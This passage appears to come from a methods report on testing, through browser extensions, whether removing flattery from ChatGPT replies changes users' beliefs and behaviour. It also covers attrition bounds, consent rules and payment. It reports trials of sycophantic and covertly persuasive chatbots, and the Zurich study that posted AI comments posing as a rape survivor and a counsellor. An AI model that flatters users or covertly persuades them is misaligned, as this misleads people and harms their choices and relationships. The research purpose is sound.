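| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | 12 conversations in three weeks | Smaller preference for advice from people, *d* = 0.19; lower social satisfaction, *d* = 0.20 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking or cold chatbot | 5–10 minutes each weekday for four weeks | Sadness at separation 6 points higher out of 100; no measurable change in emotional health |
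| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and type of topic | About 5 minutes a day for four weeks | Loneliness differed by 0.03–0.04 points on a 1–4 scale, after adjusting for time spent |
| Guingrich and Graziano | AI companion or word games | At least 10 minutes a day for three weeks | No significant effect on loneliness |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice or hobby chat | One 20-minute conversation | 75.6% reported following advice, compared with 59.5%; no lasting difference in well-being |
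| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion* | Secretly persuasive or ordinary chatbot | Eight weeks of use on a research platform | Opinion shifted by 0.034 standard deviations |

The clearest effects were on how people felt about the chatbot and whether they would turn to it again. Effects on how people felt about their social lives were smaller and less certain. General well-being and an opinion that people seldom discussed hardly changed. This order makes sense, because a few minutes of chat a day is only one of many things that affect well-being, along with work, family and health.

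Participants in these trials spent little time with the chatbots. Five minutes a day for 28 days comes to less than two and a half hours, and the daily sessions with Replika added up to a little over three. Someone who confides in a chatbot for half an hour every evening would exceed both totals within a week. These trials can't show whether such heavy use would have a much larger effect or about the same one.

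The effect sizes aren't strictly comparable either. For outcomes measured repeatedly, Ibrahim and colleagues divided the difference between groups by the spread of people's average answers over the trial. Averaging evens out day-to-day variation, which makes the spread smaller and *d* larger than the same difference would give in a single final survey.

An effect of 0.20 therefore looks optimistic for a swap. The sycophancy trial found effects of about that size on topics where flattery was likely to matter, but many ordinary conversations are about recipes or spreadsheets. The effect could be much smaller when the relevant subject seldom comes up, judging by the 0.034 found in the opinion trial. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power would take about 13,600 people per group before adjusting for starting opinions.

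### What assigned sessions leave out

In most of these trials, the researchers decided when people would talk to a chatbot and what about. This ensures that everyone receives the treatment, but it removes one of the main ways engagement tuning might affect people, which is by bringing them back more often. If a participant has exactly 12 sessions whichever chatbot she gets, the trial can't detect that she would have chosen to have 40 with one of them. The extra time people spent with the voice versions of ChatGPT suggests that design can affect use even when researchers set a daily minimum.

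Trials that assign topics also can't show how people choose what to discuss. In ordinary life, Nadia might take her quarrel to a chatbot because she expects it to agree with her, and ask a friend when she wants an honest opinion. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, rather than that it gave the most useful advice.

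The research chatbots lacked some features of commercial ones. Those in the sycophancy trial kept no memory between conversations, so they couldn't base their flattery on what a user had told them the week before. Most of the trials also used GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, which are now old, and newer assistants may flatter people less often or more persuasively.

Participants could also keep using other chatbots. Nearly half of the people in the trial by Fang and colleagues already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week. In the sycophancy trial, the group without a chatbot had no task between its two surveys, and some of its members presumably kept asking ChatGPT for advice. These trials therefore measure the effect of adding a research chatbot to people's usual habits, whereas a browser swap would change the responses they get from the chatbots they already use.

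A possible compromise would be to let people use a research platform freely, as in the opinion trial, and randomly assign them to sycophantic or neutral replies, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. Participants would choose their own topics and hours, and the researchers would control the whole conversation, including its memory. This proposal would still miss people who wouldn't give up ChatGPT for a research platform. But it would show how often flattery comes up in conversations that people choose to have, which the designers of a browser swap need to know before deciding how many people to recruit.

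## Measuring change over weeks and what distorts it

A swap study needs separate measures of belief and behaviour, because one can change without the other. Balanced replies might persuade Nadia that her sister is less to blame than she thought, but she may still be too embarrassed to return her sister's calls. Or she may blame her sister as much as ever, but call because their mother has had a fall.

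Existing trials have found effects on satisfaction without effects on behaviour, and the reverse. In the three-week trial of flattering and neutral chatbots by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattery affected people's satisfaction with their social lives but not the time they spent with others. When Agarwal and Sen hid Google's AI answers, people's clicks changed but their satisfaction did not.

### Choosing the measures

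The simplest measure of a belief is a rating that people give several times, such as Nadia's 0-to-10 rating of blame. The wording has to stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues first asked people about seeking advice from AI chatbots in general, but in the weekly surveys they asked about the chatbot each person had been assigned. They therefore left the starting answer out of their main analysis. Including it didn't change their conclusion, but a browser study may need the precision that a good starting measure provides.

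Some subjects have right answers, so researchers can test what participants know. If Nadia has been asking about residential care, they can test whether she knows what it costs. They should mix false statements with true ones, because some people agree with everything. The recognition questions in the advertisement study by Lam and colleagues worked in a similar way. Subtracting the rate of false recognition from the rate of correct recognition gives 20.1 points before the swap and 15.6 after it, so participants became worse at telling which advertisements they had seen.

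Researchers can also ask how sure people are. One common score is

penalty = (stated probability − truth)²

where truth is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Someone who is 100% sure of a false statement gets a penalty of 1, and someone who is 60% sure gets 0.36. A flattering assistant might leave Nadia's answers unchanged but make her more certain of them, which only a confidence rating would detect. Her sister's share of the blame has no agreed right answer, so there researchers can measure how sure she is but not whether she ought to be.

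For behaviour, the extension can log how often Nadia opens the chatbot or whether she follows a link to a carers' charity. It can't log a phone call to her sister, so researchers have to ask about that, preferably with a specific question such as how many times the sisters spoke this week.

A choice with real stakes is harder to fake. At the end of the study, researchers could let Nadia choose between a £20 voucher for herself and a £30 voucher for a meal with a relative. Her choice would also depend on how far away her sister lives, but random assignment should balance such differences between the groups.

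Researchers should name one main belief and one main behaviour in advance. Testing both at the usual 5% level gives up to a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing each at 2.5% limits that chance to 5% but requires about 21% more people for the same power.

### Why the timing matters

A rating given straight after a chat mostly reflects how the chat felt. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better after sessions with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. They also found it more helpful and intended more strongly to act on its advice. But surveys taken before and after the three weeks showed no significant benefits. If the researchers had only had the session ratings, they might have concluded that flattery was good for people.

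Even a survey at the end of a study can pick up a temporary effect:

effect on the last day = part that lasts + part that fades

Only a later survey can separate the two parts. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their experiment on X ended, and they say they don't know whether the warmer feelings towards the other party lasted.

Researchers could survey participants on the last day of a month-long swap and again four weeks later. If Nadia's rating of blame had gone back up by then, the change might have faded by itself, or ChatGPT's usual replies might have reversed it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by continuing the swap for a random half of the treatment group.

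### Asking again when something happens

Four weeks is an arbitrary interval, because Nadia may act on some advice the next morning and on other advice months later. BITE, the Chrome extension by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, ties the second question to an event rather than a fixed interval.

After a user has rated a conversation for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness, the extension watches Gmail for an email on the same topic. It divides the number of distinct words that the email and the conversation share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If the result is above 0.5, it shows her the conversation again. She reports whether it influenced her decision and whether she would now rate it differently. She can also choose to share a record of the websites she visited in between.

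In the pilot, 71 of the 182 conversations received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32. Relying on ChatGPT, one participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. A rating taken straight after that chat would not have shown her change of mind.

The numbers are weak evidence of a general pattern. Trust was the only one of the five qualities to show a statistically significant change, and only barely (p = 0.045). The study also had no comparison group, so the change may have occurred because people are more critical the second time they read something.

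The matching rule will miss many related emails. An email with 50 distinct words can never match a conversation with 300, even if they are closely related. A match also doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues point out.

Using BITE in a swap study would create another problem. If balanced replies made people more likely to email their relatives, the treatment group would receive more follow-up questions, about different kinds of conversation, so the two groups' answers would not be comparable despite random assignment. Researchers could avoid this by asking both groups about a random selection of earlier conversations at fixed intervals.

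### What random assignment cancels out

A lot can happen to Nadia in a month besides the swap. As a simple model,

change in the swap group = outside events + being watched + repeated surveys + swap

change in the control group = outside events + being watched + repeated surveys

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the effect of the swap. This works if both groups are studied at the same time and other influences affect them equally.

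**Outside events** usually meet those conditions. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people between 7 July and 14 August 2024, during which Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. About 4% of participants reported seeing more political posts, at similar rates in every group. Without control groups, this might have looked like an effect of the extension. If recruitment takes weeks, researchers should assign people to both groups throughout, so that neither group has more people who joined before a major event. The result may still apply only to similar periods.

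**Being watched** may make people more careful. Nadia might ask fewer personal questions or check more of the advice she gets. The swap would then have less flattery to remove, so the estimated effect would probably be too small. Reminders can have the opposite influence. Piccardi's team emailed participants every evening suggesting they check their feeds, which may have increased exposure in both groups. A week or two of observation before the swap gives people time to get used to the extension.

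**Repeated surveys** can draw participants' attention to the behaviour being studied. One BITE participant said the questions had made her notice how readily the chatbot affirmed her, and she became more critical of its praise. In a study of flattery, this could make the control group less susceptible to flattering replies and shrink the difference between groups. To check, researchers could give a random half of each group only the first and last surveys. If the swap has a similar effect in both halves, the surveys in between probably aren't distorting it much.

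**Product updates** can change the comparison even though they reach both groups. If OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering halfway through, the control group's replies would become more like the swapped ones and the effect would shrink. A more flattering update would increase it. Researchers can detect such changes by sending a fixed set of questions through the website every day, and can plan in advance to report the periods before and after an update separately. A page redesign can also stop the swap from working, which affects only the treatment group.

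### When more people leave one group

Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but they can become different as people drop out. Suppose the people who most dislike being contradicted leave the swap group. Those who remain will be unusually open-minded, so the swap will seem to reduce blame more than it does. The bias could also run the other way. If balanced advice helps some people make up with their sisters, they may lose interest in the study and leave, and the swap will seem to reduce blame less than it does.

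Piccardi and colleagues tested whether the treatment and control groups had lost different shares or different kinds of people, and found no evidence of either. In the flattery trial, 15.7% of people with a chatbot failed to complete all 12 sessions, while 10% of those without one failed to complete both surveys. The reported test showed no significant difference in attrition, but it appears to cover only the three chatbot groups, so the comparison between people with and without a chatbot is less secure.

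Ibrahim and colleagues handled missing answers with a method that assumes they are "missing at random", meaning that, among people with the same recorded answers, those who leave would have later answered much as those who stay do. The assumption would fail if Nadia left because of a terrible row with her sister that she never reported.

Another method calculates how much the missing answers could matter. Lee (2008) developed it in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* to study Job Corps, an American job training programme. Researchers can observe wages only for people who have jobs, and the training may affect who gets one. Similarly, they can observe Nadia's final rating only if she stays to give it. In the 2005 version of the paper, Lee describes the method as generally applicable to attrition that isn't random.

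Suppose researchers assign 100 people to each group, and 90 stay in the control group but only 80 in the swap group. The 90 control participants rate blame at an average of 7.0, and the 80 swap participants rate it at 6.0, so the apparent effect is −1.0. If the swap drove away the difference, ten of the 90 are people who would have left had they been assigned to the swap. Nobody knows which ten, but their share of the fuller group is

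(0.90 − 0.80) ÷ 0.90 = 1/9

The researchers now consider the two extremes:

- If the ten gave the highest ratings, averaging 9.4, removing them leaves 80 people with an average of (630 − 94) ÷ 80 = 6.7. The effect is 6.0 − 6.7 = −0.7.
- If the ten gave the lowest ratings, averaging 3.8, removing them leaves an average of (630 − 38) ÷ 80 = 7.4. The effect is 6.0 − 7.4 = −1.4.

The effect therefore lies between −1.4 and −0.7, before allowing for chance error. It applies only to people who would have stayed in the study whichever group they were assigned to.

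These bounds can be too wide to be useful when effects are small. If ratings follow a bell curve, removing one ninth from either end moves the average by about 0.21 standard deviations. An apparent effect of 0.20, the size assumed in the sample-size calculation, would then have bounds of roughly −0.01 and 0.41. Recruiting more people wouldn't narrow the bounds, but using people's starting answers would. If these correlated at 0.7 with the final answers, and the extra departures were spread evenly across starting answers, the bounds would be about 0.05 and 0.35.

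The method assumes *monotonicity*, which here means that the swap to balanced replies may make some people leave but never makes anyone stay who would have left with ordinary ones. This could be false if Owen finds flattery tiresome and stays only because the swap removes it. *Partial Identification*, a set of lecture slides, describes a partial check. If equal shares of both groups stay but those who stay differ between the groups in their starting characteristics, the assumption probably fails.

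Semenova (2020), in *Better Lee Bounds*, found that the assumption failed in Job Corps, the programme for which Lee had developed the method. She proposes a weaker version that has to hold only among people with the same characteristics. The swap could then drive lonely people away and encourage sceptical people to stay, as long as it didn't do both to people of the same kind.

Preventing attrition is better than correcting for it. Researchers should invite people to answer the final survey even if they have removed the extension. Piccardi's team didn't send the final survey to people who had loaded their feeds fewer than ten times, and Agarwal and Sen analysed survey answers only from people who had stayed active for the full two weeks. Both rules exclude people for what they did after assignment, which the treatment may have influenced. Screening people on their behaviour before assignment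 is safer, as Agarwal and Sen also did with 20 days of browsing history.

### Turning off the extension or changing device

Nadia may stay in the study but turn off the extension when she wants reassurance. She then gets ChatGPT's original replies, which makes the groups more alike and shrinks the estimated effect. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because people in the control group have less reason to turn theirs off.

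Lam and colleagues relied on people to report such behaviour. Agarwal and Sen used software that detected removals and workarounds. They also asked about temporary disabling in the final survey, after paying people and telling them that their answers wouldn't affect payment, which makes honest answers easier to give.

Moving to a phone or another browser dilutes the treatment in the same way and can also distort the measures of behaviour. If balanced replies drive Nadia to ask about her sister on her phone instead, the laptop log will contain fewer of these conversations, and researchers might wrongly conclude that she relies on the chatbot less. Agarwal and Sen asked whether people had used other browsers or moved some browsing to another device, and found no meaningful difference between their two main groups. In a chatbot study, participants could also share their account's conversation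 history, which would normally include chats from their phones.

### Noticing the change and guessing the purpose

Nadia might notice that ChatGPT has become less flattering without knowing why. She might also guess that the researchers think flattery is harmful and give answers that fit that view (a demand effect). A helpful participant who guessed correctly would probably exaggerate the effect, while one who resented the interference might understate it.

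At the end of the X experiment, Piccardi and colleagues asked an open question about whether the extension had affected people's experience. Overall, 74.2% said it had not, and the rate was similar in all four groups, from 72.9% to 76.4%. About a quarter of the people in the control groups did not answer that way, even though their posts were in the original order. Some of them may have noticed the delay, which affected everyone, but only 2.8% of participants mentioned a slowdown.

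The researchers also trained a program to predict from each answer whether its writer was in a treatment or control group, and it did no better than chance. This is good evidence that people's experiences didn't reveal their group, but weaker evidence that nobody guessed the study's purpose, since participants had repeatedly rated their feelings about the other party.

Agarwal and Sen asked a more direct question about the search page, and over 95% of people noticed no change or were unsure. This figure can't be compared with the 74.2%, because an open question about any effect on someone's experience can be answered in many more ways. Agarwal and Sen also asked people what they thought the study was about.

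Neither result is very reassuring for a chatbot study. Nothing on a search page shows that a summary has been removed, and few people remember the order of their posts, but Nadia will read advice about her sister closely. Participants in the flattery trial didn't know which version they had, but they could still describe how it behaved. When they rated at the end how validating and how challenging their chatbot had been, the ratings differed between versions as intended.

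People may also notice a pattern that they would miss in a single reply. After the advertisement swap, participants recognised individual advertisements about as often as before, but thought they recognised fewer of the advertisements in the week's collage. Lam and colleagues suggest that the collage as a whole looked unfamiliar.

Researchers can make the study's purpose harder to guess by mixing questions about the sister with questions about unrelated subjects. They can wait until the end to ask participants what they think the purpose was, so that the question doesn't prompt guesses earlier. They shouldn't remove everyone who guessed correctly, because more people may do so in the swap group, and removing them would make the groups unequal again. Logged actions and choices with real stakes are a better safeguard, since few people would give up a voucher they wanted just to please a researcher.

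### Who is missing from the sample

Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the people who take part. It doesn't make them similar to everyone else who uses a chatbot.

Many potential participants are lost before the experiment begins. On one of the two survey platforms that Piccardi's team used, 4,293 people started the screening task, but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X. The main obstacle was an unsupported device or browser, such as a phone. Of the people recruited from that platform, 798 completed the study. On the other platform, 1,036 of 1,333 people installed the extension, partly because the researchers had filtered for desktop users and mentioned the software in advance. Such filters reduce wasted effort, but the sample still excludes people without a supported device or browser.

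Agarwal and Sen checked participants' browsing histories and required visits to at least 25 websites; the average participant had visited about 200. BITE also required an active Gmail account, and 69% of the conversations it captured were about homework. Someone who mostly uses a chatbot on her phone to talk about her marriage would be unlikely to appear in either study.

People who refuse to install tracking software may also have the most private conversations, and flattery could have the most influence in those conversations. A sample without these people might then underestimate flattery's effect. But people who readily trust an extension may also readily trust a chatbot, which would make the estimate too high. Researchers could learn more by giving everyone the opening survey before mentioning the installation, then comparing those who agree to install with those who decline.

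Quotas and weights can only partly correct an unrepresentative sample. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the US census on age, gender and ethnicity, but everyone in it was a paid survey-taker on Prolific. Researchers can give older people's answers more weight if a sample has too few of them, but weighting can't make up for a sample that has nobody who uses a chatbot only on a phone.

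## Consent, payment and permission

Before Nadia installs the extension, researchers have to decide what to tell her. If they explain that they will remove flattery from ChatGPT's replies to half the participants, to see whether flattery turns people against their relatives, she would probably look for flattery in every reply, even in the control group. She might also answer questions about her sister with the theory in mind. If they tell her only that they are studying how people use the internet, she will behave more naturally, but she won't have agreed to let them change the advice she uses to decide whether to call her sister.

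Most facts about a study cause no such conflict. Nadia needs to know that the software copies her conversations, and telling her reveals little about the theory. Mentioning flattery would reveal a lot, but she can make a sensible decision without knowing about it. Telling her that the replies themselves will change is more difficult, because it could make her suspicious of everything she reads, yet few people would want to join without being told.

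### A consent page that withholds the purpose

Danaë Metaxa, a co-author of the advertising audit, leads a ten-day study by the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University. Volunteers sign up through Intervenr. According to the consent page, the extension records browsing activity, copies pages from Google, ChatGPT and Gemini, and "may also alter your experience of Google Search". Volunteers receive $10 for completing the whole study, including two short surveys. The researchers say they can't disclose the full purpose beforehand and promise to explain it at the end.

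The page mentions no changes to replies from ChatGPT or Gemini, so it isn't evidence that anyone has swapped a chatbot's replies.

The researchers clearly disclose the copying, which is the most intrusive part, and volunteers know they are consenting without full information. The warning about Google Search is vaguer and could cover anything from moving a link to removing every AI Overview. That is probably acceptable for search, because someone who misses something can search again. A similar warning about ChatGPT would be too vague, because Nadia might act on a single altered reply without noticing that anything was missing.

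For a study of flattery, researchers could tell her that:

- for four weeks, software may change both the wording and the advice in her chatbot's replies;
- a computer will decide at random whether hers change;
- the researchers will explain at the end which feature they were studying;
- the software is designed to leave replies about medicines and emergencies alone;
- she can turn it off at any time.

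She would then know the main risk without knowing that the study is about flattery. To check whether this wording hides too much, researchers could show it to one group of strangers and a full explanation to another, then compare how many in each group agree to join. UNC Charlotte's *Exemption Category 3 Guidance* (2023) includes a similar test for studies that seek an exemption from full ethical review. Researchers may withhold information only if it is unlikely to meaningfully affect people's willingness to take part.

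### What US rules allow

American universities have ethics committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs), that review research on people. The main federal rules cover research that the government conducts or supports, though many universities apply similar standards to other research too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), researchers must normally tell participants the study's purposes, length, procedures and foreseeable risks, and that they can leave without penalty.

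An IRB can let researchers omit or change some of this information if:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers couldn't practicably do it otherwise;
- any use of information that identifies people is necessary in that form;
- the change won't harm participants' rights or welfare;
- participants receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

Northeastern University's *Waiver or alteration of informed consent* (2023) gives debriefing after deception as an example of the last condition. "Whenever appropriate" leaves the IRB some discretion, but a study that secretly changes personal advice clearly needs to debrief its participants.

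An IRB that alters consent in this way must still ensure that participants get the information a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. This requirement supports withholding the word "flattery" but not the fact that replies will change. An IRB may also waive consent under the same conditions, but a browser study could hardly claim that asking for consent is impracticable, since participants have to install the software themselves.

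It is less clear whether a chatbot swap involves minimal risk. The rules compare a study's risks with those of daily life or routine physical and psychological tests (Blizovsky, 2026, *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research*, in Hebrew). Researchers could argue that flattering chatbots are already part of daily life, so making one less flattering adds little risk. The argument is less convincing if the swap makes the chatbot more flattering than usual, or if participants are in a crisis.

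One exemption from most of these requirements covers what the rules call benign behavioural interventions. The University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3)* reproduces the rule, which requires an intervention to be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant lasting adverse effect. The rule's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles in a noisy room.

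A swap lasting weeks does not fit the requirement to be "brief" well. In a guide published by the US health department (HHS, 2017), the department's advisory committee interprets "brief" as a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. In one example, nursing-home staff play music in patients' rooms every night for two weeks. The committee considers the music harmless but the study ineligible because it lasts too long.

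The committee also interprets the exemption as covering only data from participants' own answers, information they enter, or observation such as video recording. This interpretation excludes step counts from a Fitbit, and it may also exclude a browser extension's automatic log. The exemption allows deception only if participants agree in advance to be misled or kept unaware, and even that agreement isn't always enough. In another of the committee's examples, students know that researchers are withholding something, but the study is ineligible because a fake dating app rejects them, which could humiliate them.

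The guide is advice rather than law. A study that doesn't qualify for the exemption isn't prohibited, but an IRB has to review it, perhaps through a faster procedure for low-risk research.

These rules may change. Blizovsky reports that the health department plans to widen exemptions for some low-risk research and clarify what counts as undue influence on participants. As of October 2026 there was no full text of the new exemptions, so researchers couldn't yet plan around them.

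### Experiments on people who hadn't agreed

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment in which Facebook hid some positive or negative posts from the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in 2012. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts, and the same was true for negative ones.

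Facebook didn't ask these users to join an experiment. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting the company's data policy when they opened their accounts. Critics replied that agreeing to a general policy isn't informed consent, and that users had no chance to refuse or to learn about the experiment afterwards. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules.

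Adam Kramer, the Facebook researcher who led the study, defended it by saying that the company wanted to test the worry that friends' cheerful posts might make users miserable. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued more broadly that people often object to a company comparing two policies, even when they would accept it imposing either one on everyone without evidence. In her view, Facebook was already choosing which posts people saw, and the experiment could at least reveal the consequences.

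That is a good argument for testing products, but it doesn't show that researchers shouldn't ask for consent. Jeffrey Hancock co-wrote both the Facebook paper and the paper by Piccardi and colleagues about an experiment on X. In the X experiment, the researchers disclosed only essential information about the study's purpose. Everyone consented before installing the extension, and the researchers still detected effects on people's feelings.

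Asking for consent makes very small effects harder to study. The largest effect in the Facebook paper was about 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 39,000 people per group. Meta recruited roughly 23,000 consenting Facebook users for its chronological-feed experiment in 2020, but outside researchers would struggle to persuade that many people to install an extension.

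The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, which came to light in 2025, involved more direct deception. Researchers used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some comments were written as if by people with relevant experiences, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers also used AI to guess some users' age, gender and politics from their earlier posts and tailor comments to match.

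The researchers argued that people who knew they were talking to an AI would have responded differently. They said they had checked every comment for harm, and that society needed to know how persuasive such systems could be because malicious groups could use them too. The forum's moderators objected that its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments and that users had come to talk to people. They added that OpenAI had studied persuasion using posts from the same forum without experimenting on its users. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the complaints, the researchers decided not to publish.

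In both cases, researchers concealed that an experiment was taking place. A consented swap would conceal only which feature was under study and perhaps which group each person was in. It would also limit who sees the altered material. With software like *Outer Limits*, which keeps altered posts off Reddit itself, researchers could study much of what interested the Zurich team, though participants would know they were in a study.

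### What researchers pay

| Study | Payment | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | $0.25 for screening, then $10 for each of three steps | Set-up and two surveys over two weeks |
| Piccardi and colleagues | $0.50 for screening, then $20 on finishing | Two surveys and ten days of using X |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A median of $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for completing every session | 12 chatbot conversations in three weeks |
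| University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University | $10 on finishing | Installation and two surveys over ten days |

How these amounts compare depends on what counts as work. Lam and colleagues calculate that their participants earned at least $40 an hour, because each of the three steps took 10 to 15 minutes, but they do not count time spent using the web with the extension running. On the same basis, participants in the Penn and Northeastern study earn between $17 and $30 an hour, since installation and the surveys should take 20 to 35 minutes in total.

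Participants in the X experiment spent about half an hour on the two main surveys, so their pay for that time also came to $40 an hour. But they averaged nearly 44 minutes a day on X. If all of that counts as work, the pay was about $2.60 an hour. Many would have used X anyway, so the effective hourly rate depends on how much time they added or rearranged for the study.

The payments are modest for each person but add up in a large study. If Lam and colleagues paid for every completed step, the three steps cost about $9,650, or $40 for each person who finished. At that rate, payments for the chatbot study that began with 2,640 people would total about $63,000, not counting screening, recruitment fees and the cost of running the models.

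### How payment affects the results

Payment influences who joins. If it is too low, only people with spare time or unusual enthusiasm for research might join. A large payment might attract people who dislike the monitoring but need the money. The federal rules require researchers to minimise undue influence, and $100 means much more to someone who can't pay this month's rent than to someone who can. No single amount avoids both problems, so researchers could randomise the amount offered in a pilot and compare the volunteers each amount attracts.

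Payment can also change how people use the product. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X daily and only through its website. Besides the evening reminders, a message on the page regularly prompted people to return to the algorithmic feed. These measures make the time participants spent on X less representative of their normal use.

Paying per conversation would be worse in a chatbot study. Nadia might bring up her sister just to complete a session, or keep chatting with an assistant she no longer likes. If balanced replies would normally make people use the chatbot less, the payment could hide this effect. Researchers should pay for installation and surveys, and let participants decide how much to chat.

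Payment affects whether people feel free to leave. The Penn and Northeastern researchers tell volunteers that they can stop at any time without penalty, but pay the $10 only for full completion, so someone who leaves on day nine gets nothing. The advertising audit paid in stages, so someone who left during the swap gave up only the last $10 of $30.

In the search experiment by Agarwal and Sen, anyone who uninstalled the extension within two weeks lost the bonus. This may be why some people in the AI Mode group bypassed the extension instead of uninstalling it, or they may just have wanted their usual search page back.

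Most people in the flattery trial completed every session, and the $10 completion bonus, which the researchers spread over the three weeks, may have helped. A month-long swapping study could pay $10 for set-up, $5 at the end of each week and $10 for the final survey. People who had removed the extension could still take the survey, so someone who left after two weeks would keep $20 and could earn the last $10. Paying them for the survey would also reduce the bias from missing final answers.

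### Increasing a suspected harm

Some experiments deliberately give people more of what the researchers suspect is harmful. In the flattery trial, Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where "uncritical validation could carry a real cost". The sycophantic chatbot's advice was less considerate of others and more focused on the user than the other chatbots'.

Piccardi and colleagues, who added hostile posts to some people's feeds, argue that their work introduced no extra risk because X already reorders what people see and the added posts were already on X. This defence is too strong, because a post can be on X without reaching a particular participant, and the experiment found that the added posts made people angrier and sadder. A more accurate defence would be that the risk was small and temporary, that people had consented, and that the knowledge was worth the risk.

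Researchers could avoid this problem by only reducing the suspected harm. The control group would get ChatGPT's usual replies, and the treatment group would get less flattering ones. Nobody would receive more flattery than ChatGPT already gives. This seems the right starting point for outside researchers, who can't watch over participants as a clinic can. A clumsy rewrite might still do harm, though, by removing warmth from a reply to someone who is grieving.

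The main scientific drawback of only removing an influence is that this may not reverse its effects, as the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on X's algorithm suggests. A study that only removed flattery might therefore find no effect on long-term users, and the AI company could wrongly cite this as evidence that flattery is harmless.

Such a study also can't show what a more flattering assistant would do, which matters if companies increase engagement tuning later. And it can't check whether adding and removing flattery have opposite effects. On X, the results of adding and removing hostile posts were each only just significant, but they were much more convincing together because they went in opposite directions.

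Researchers could get some of this information by recruiting people who already plan to start using an assistant for advice. Half would get the ordinary product and half a less flattering version. This would test how flattery affects people from the beginning without making anyone's assistant more flattering than the one they chose. These people may be hard to find, and they may differ from long-term users.

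If researchers still want to add flattery, they could limit it to low-stakes subjects such as hobbies or writing style. They would learn less about family quarrels, but bad advice about a short story is easier to undo.

### Medical questions and people in crisis

Researchers should leave medical and crisis replies unchanged, because a rewrite that omits a warning could be dangerous. The software used to detect these replies will still miss some of them.

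If 1,320 people receive altered replies for a month and each asks 180 questions, the rate among the students studied by Jain and colleagues, they will receive about 238,000 replies. If 1% of these are medical and a filter catches 99% of those, it will still miss about 24 medical replies. Researchers should choose a filter that errs towards leaving ordinary replies unchanged rather than altering medical ones, even though this weakens the treatment.

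A crisis reply that is left unchanged may still give bad advice. An extension could replace harmful replies, as the software in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues did, and display a helpline number. The researchers would have to decide in advance whether a person reads flagged conversations, how quickly, and what that person does if someone seems to be in danger. They should also tell participants not to rely on the study as an emergency service.

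Screening can exclude people in an obvious crisis, but a healthy volunteer may lose her job or become depressed in week three of the study. Excluding everyone with a history of mental illness would also remove some of the people flattery might affect most. Researchers could begin with lower-risk participants and include others only if the first study finds no serious problems. Until then, they shouldn't claim the result applies to the people they excluded.

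### Other people in the conversation

Nadia can agree to share her own messages, but she will also write about her sister's behaviour and her mother's diagnosis. Under the federal rules, a person can count as a research subject if researchers obtain identifiable private information about them, even if the researchers never meet them. Her sister and mother, who have not consented, might therefore need protection too.

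On their consent page, the Penn and Northeastern researchers ask people not to install the extension on a shared device, because it could collect someone else's data. This doesn't protect people whom volunteers mention in their own chats. The researchers promise to remove identifying information as far as possible, and say they may use the remaining data in future research without asking again. Deleting names may not be enough to anonymise a long conversation. If it mentions a sister who works nights, a mother with a rare illness and a quarrel about weekend care, those details together could identify the family to anyone who knows them.

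Researchers can reduce the problem by storing less. Software could score a reply for flattery and then delete the text, keeping only a small sample for quality checks. A page like Intervenr's, where participants can view and delete their data, would also help, although Nadia may not think to delete a message about her mother.

A swap may send private messages to another company, because many designs use a second model to write or edit replies. The experiment on X sent political posts to an OpenAI model, but those posts were already in people's feeds. A conversation about a family illness is far more sensitive. Participants should know which companies will receive their messages, how long those companies will keep them and whether the companies can use them for training. Running the second model on the researchers' own machines would avoid this disclosure.

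The treatment could also affect Nadia's relatives. If altered advice leads her to stop visiting her mother, it also harms her mother, who didn't consent to the study. This is another reason to be more cautious about adding flattery than about removing it.

### Stopping early and correcting false beliefs

Researchers need rules for stopping one person's treatment and for stopping the whole trial. The rule for one person can be simple. If Nadia reports serious distress, or the software starts producing confused replies, the extension switches off and someone contacts her. She remains in the analysis and still receives the final survey.

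Deciding whether to stop the whole trial requires a statistical comparison of the groups. An independent committee could make this comparison each week, but frequent checks increase the risk of a false alarm. With five equally spaced checks at the usual 5% level, there is about a 14% chance of at least one significant result when there is no effect. To limit this risk, researchers can set a stricter threshold for early checks or divide the 5% among all the checks in advance.

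Statistical tests will also miss rare harms. Suppose 1% of people would normally have a serious personal crisis during the month, or about 13 in a control group of 1,320. If the treatment doubled the risk, about 26 people in a treatment group of the same size would have one. Even at the end of the study, that difference would be only about twice its standard error, so the committee should read individual reports of harm instead of waiting for a significant difference.

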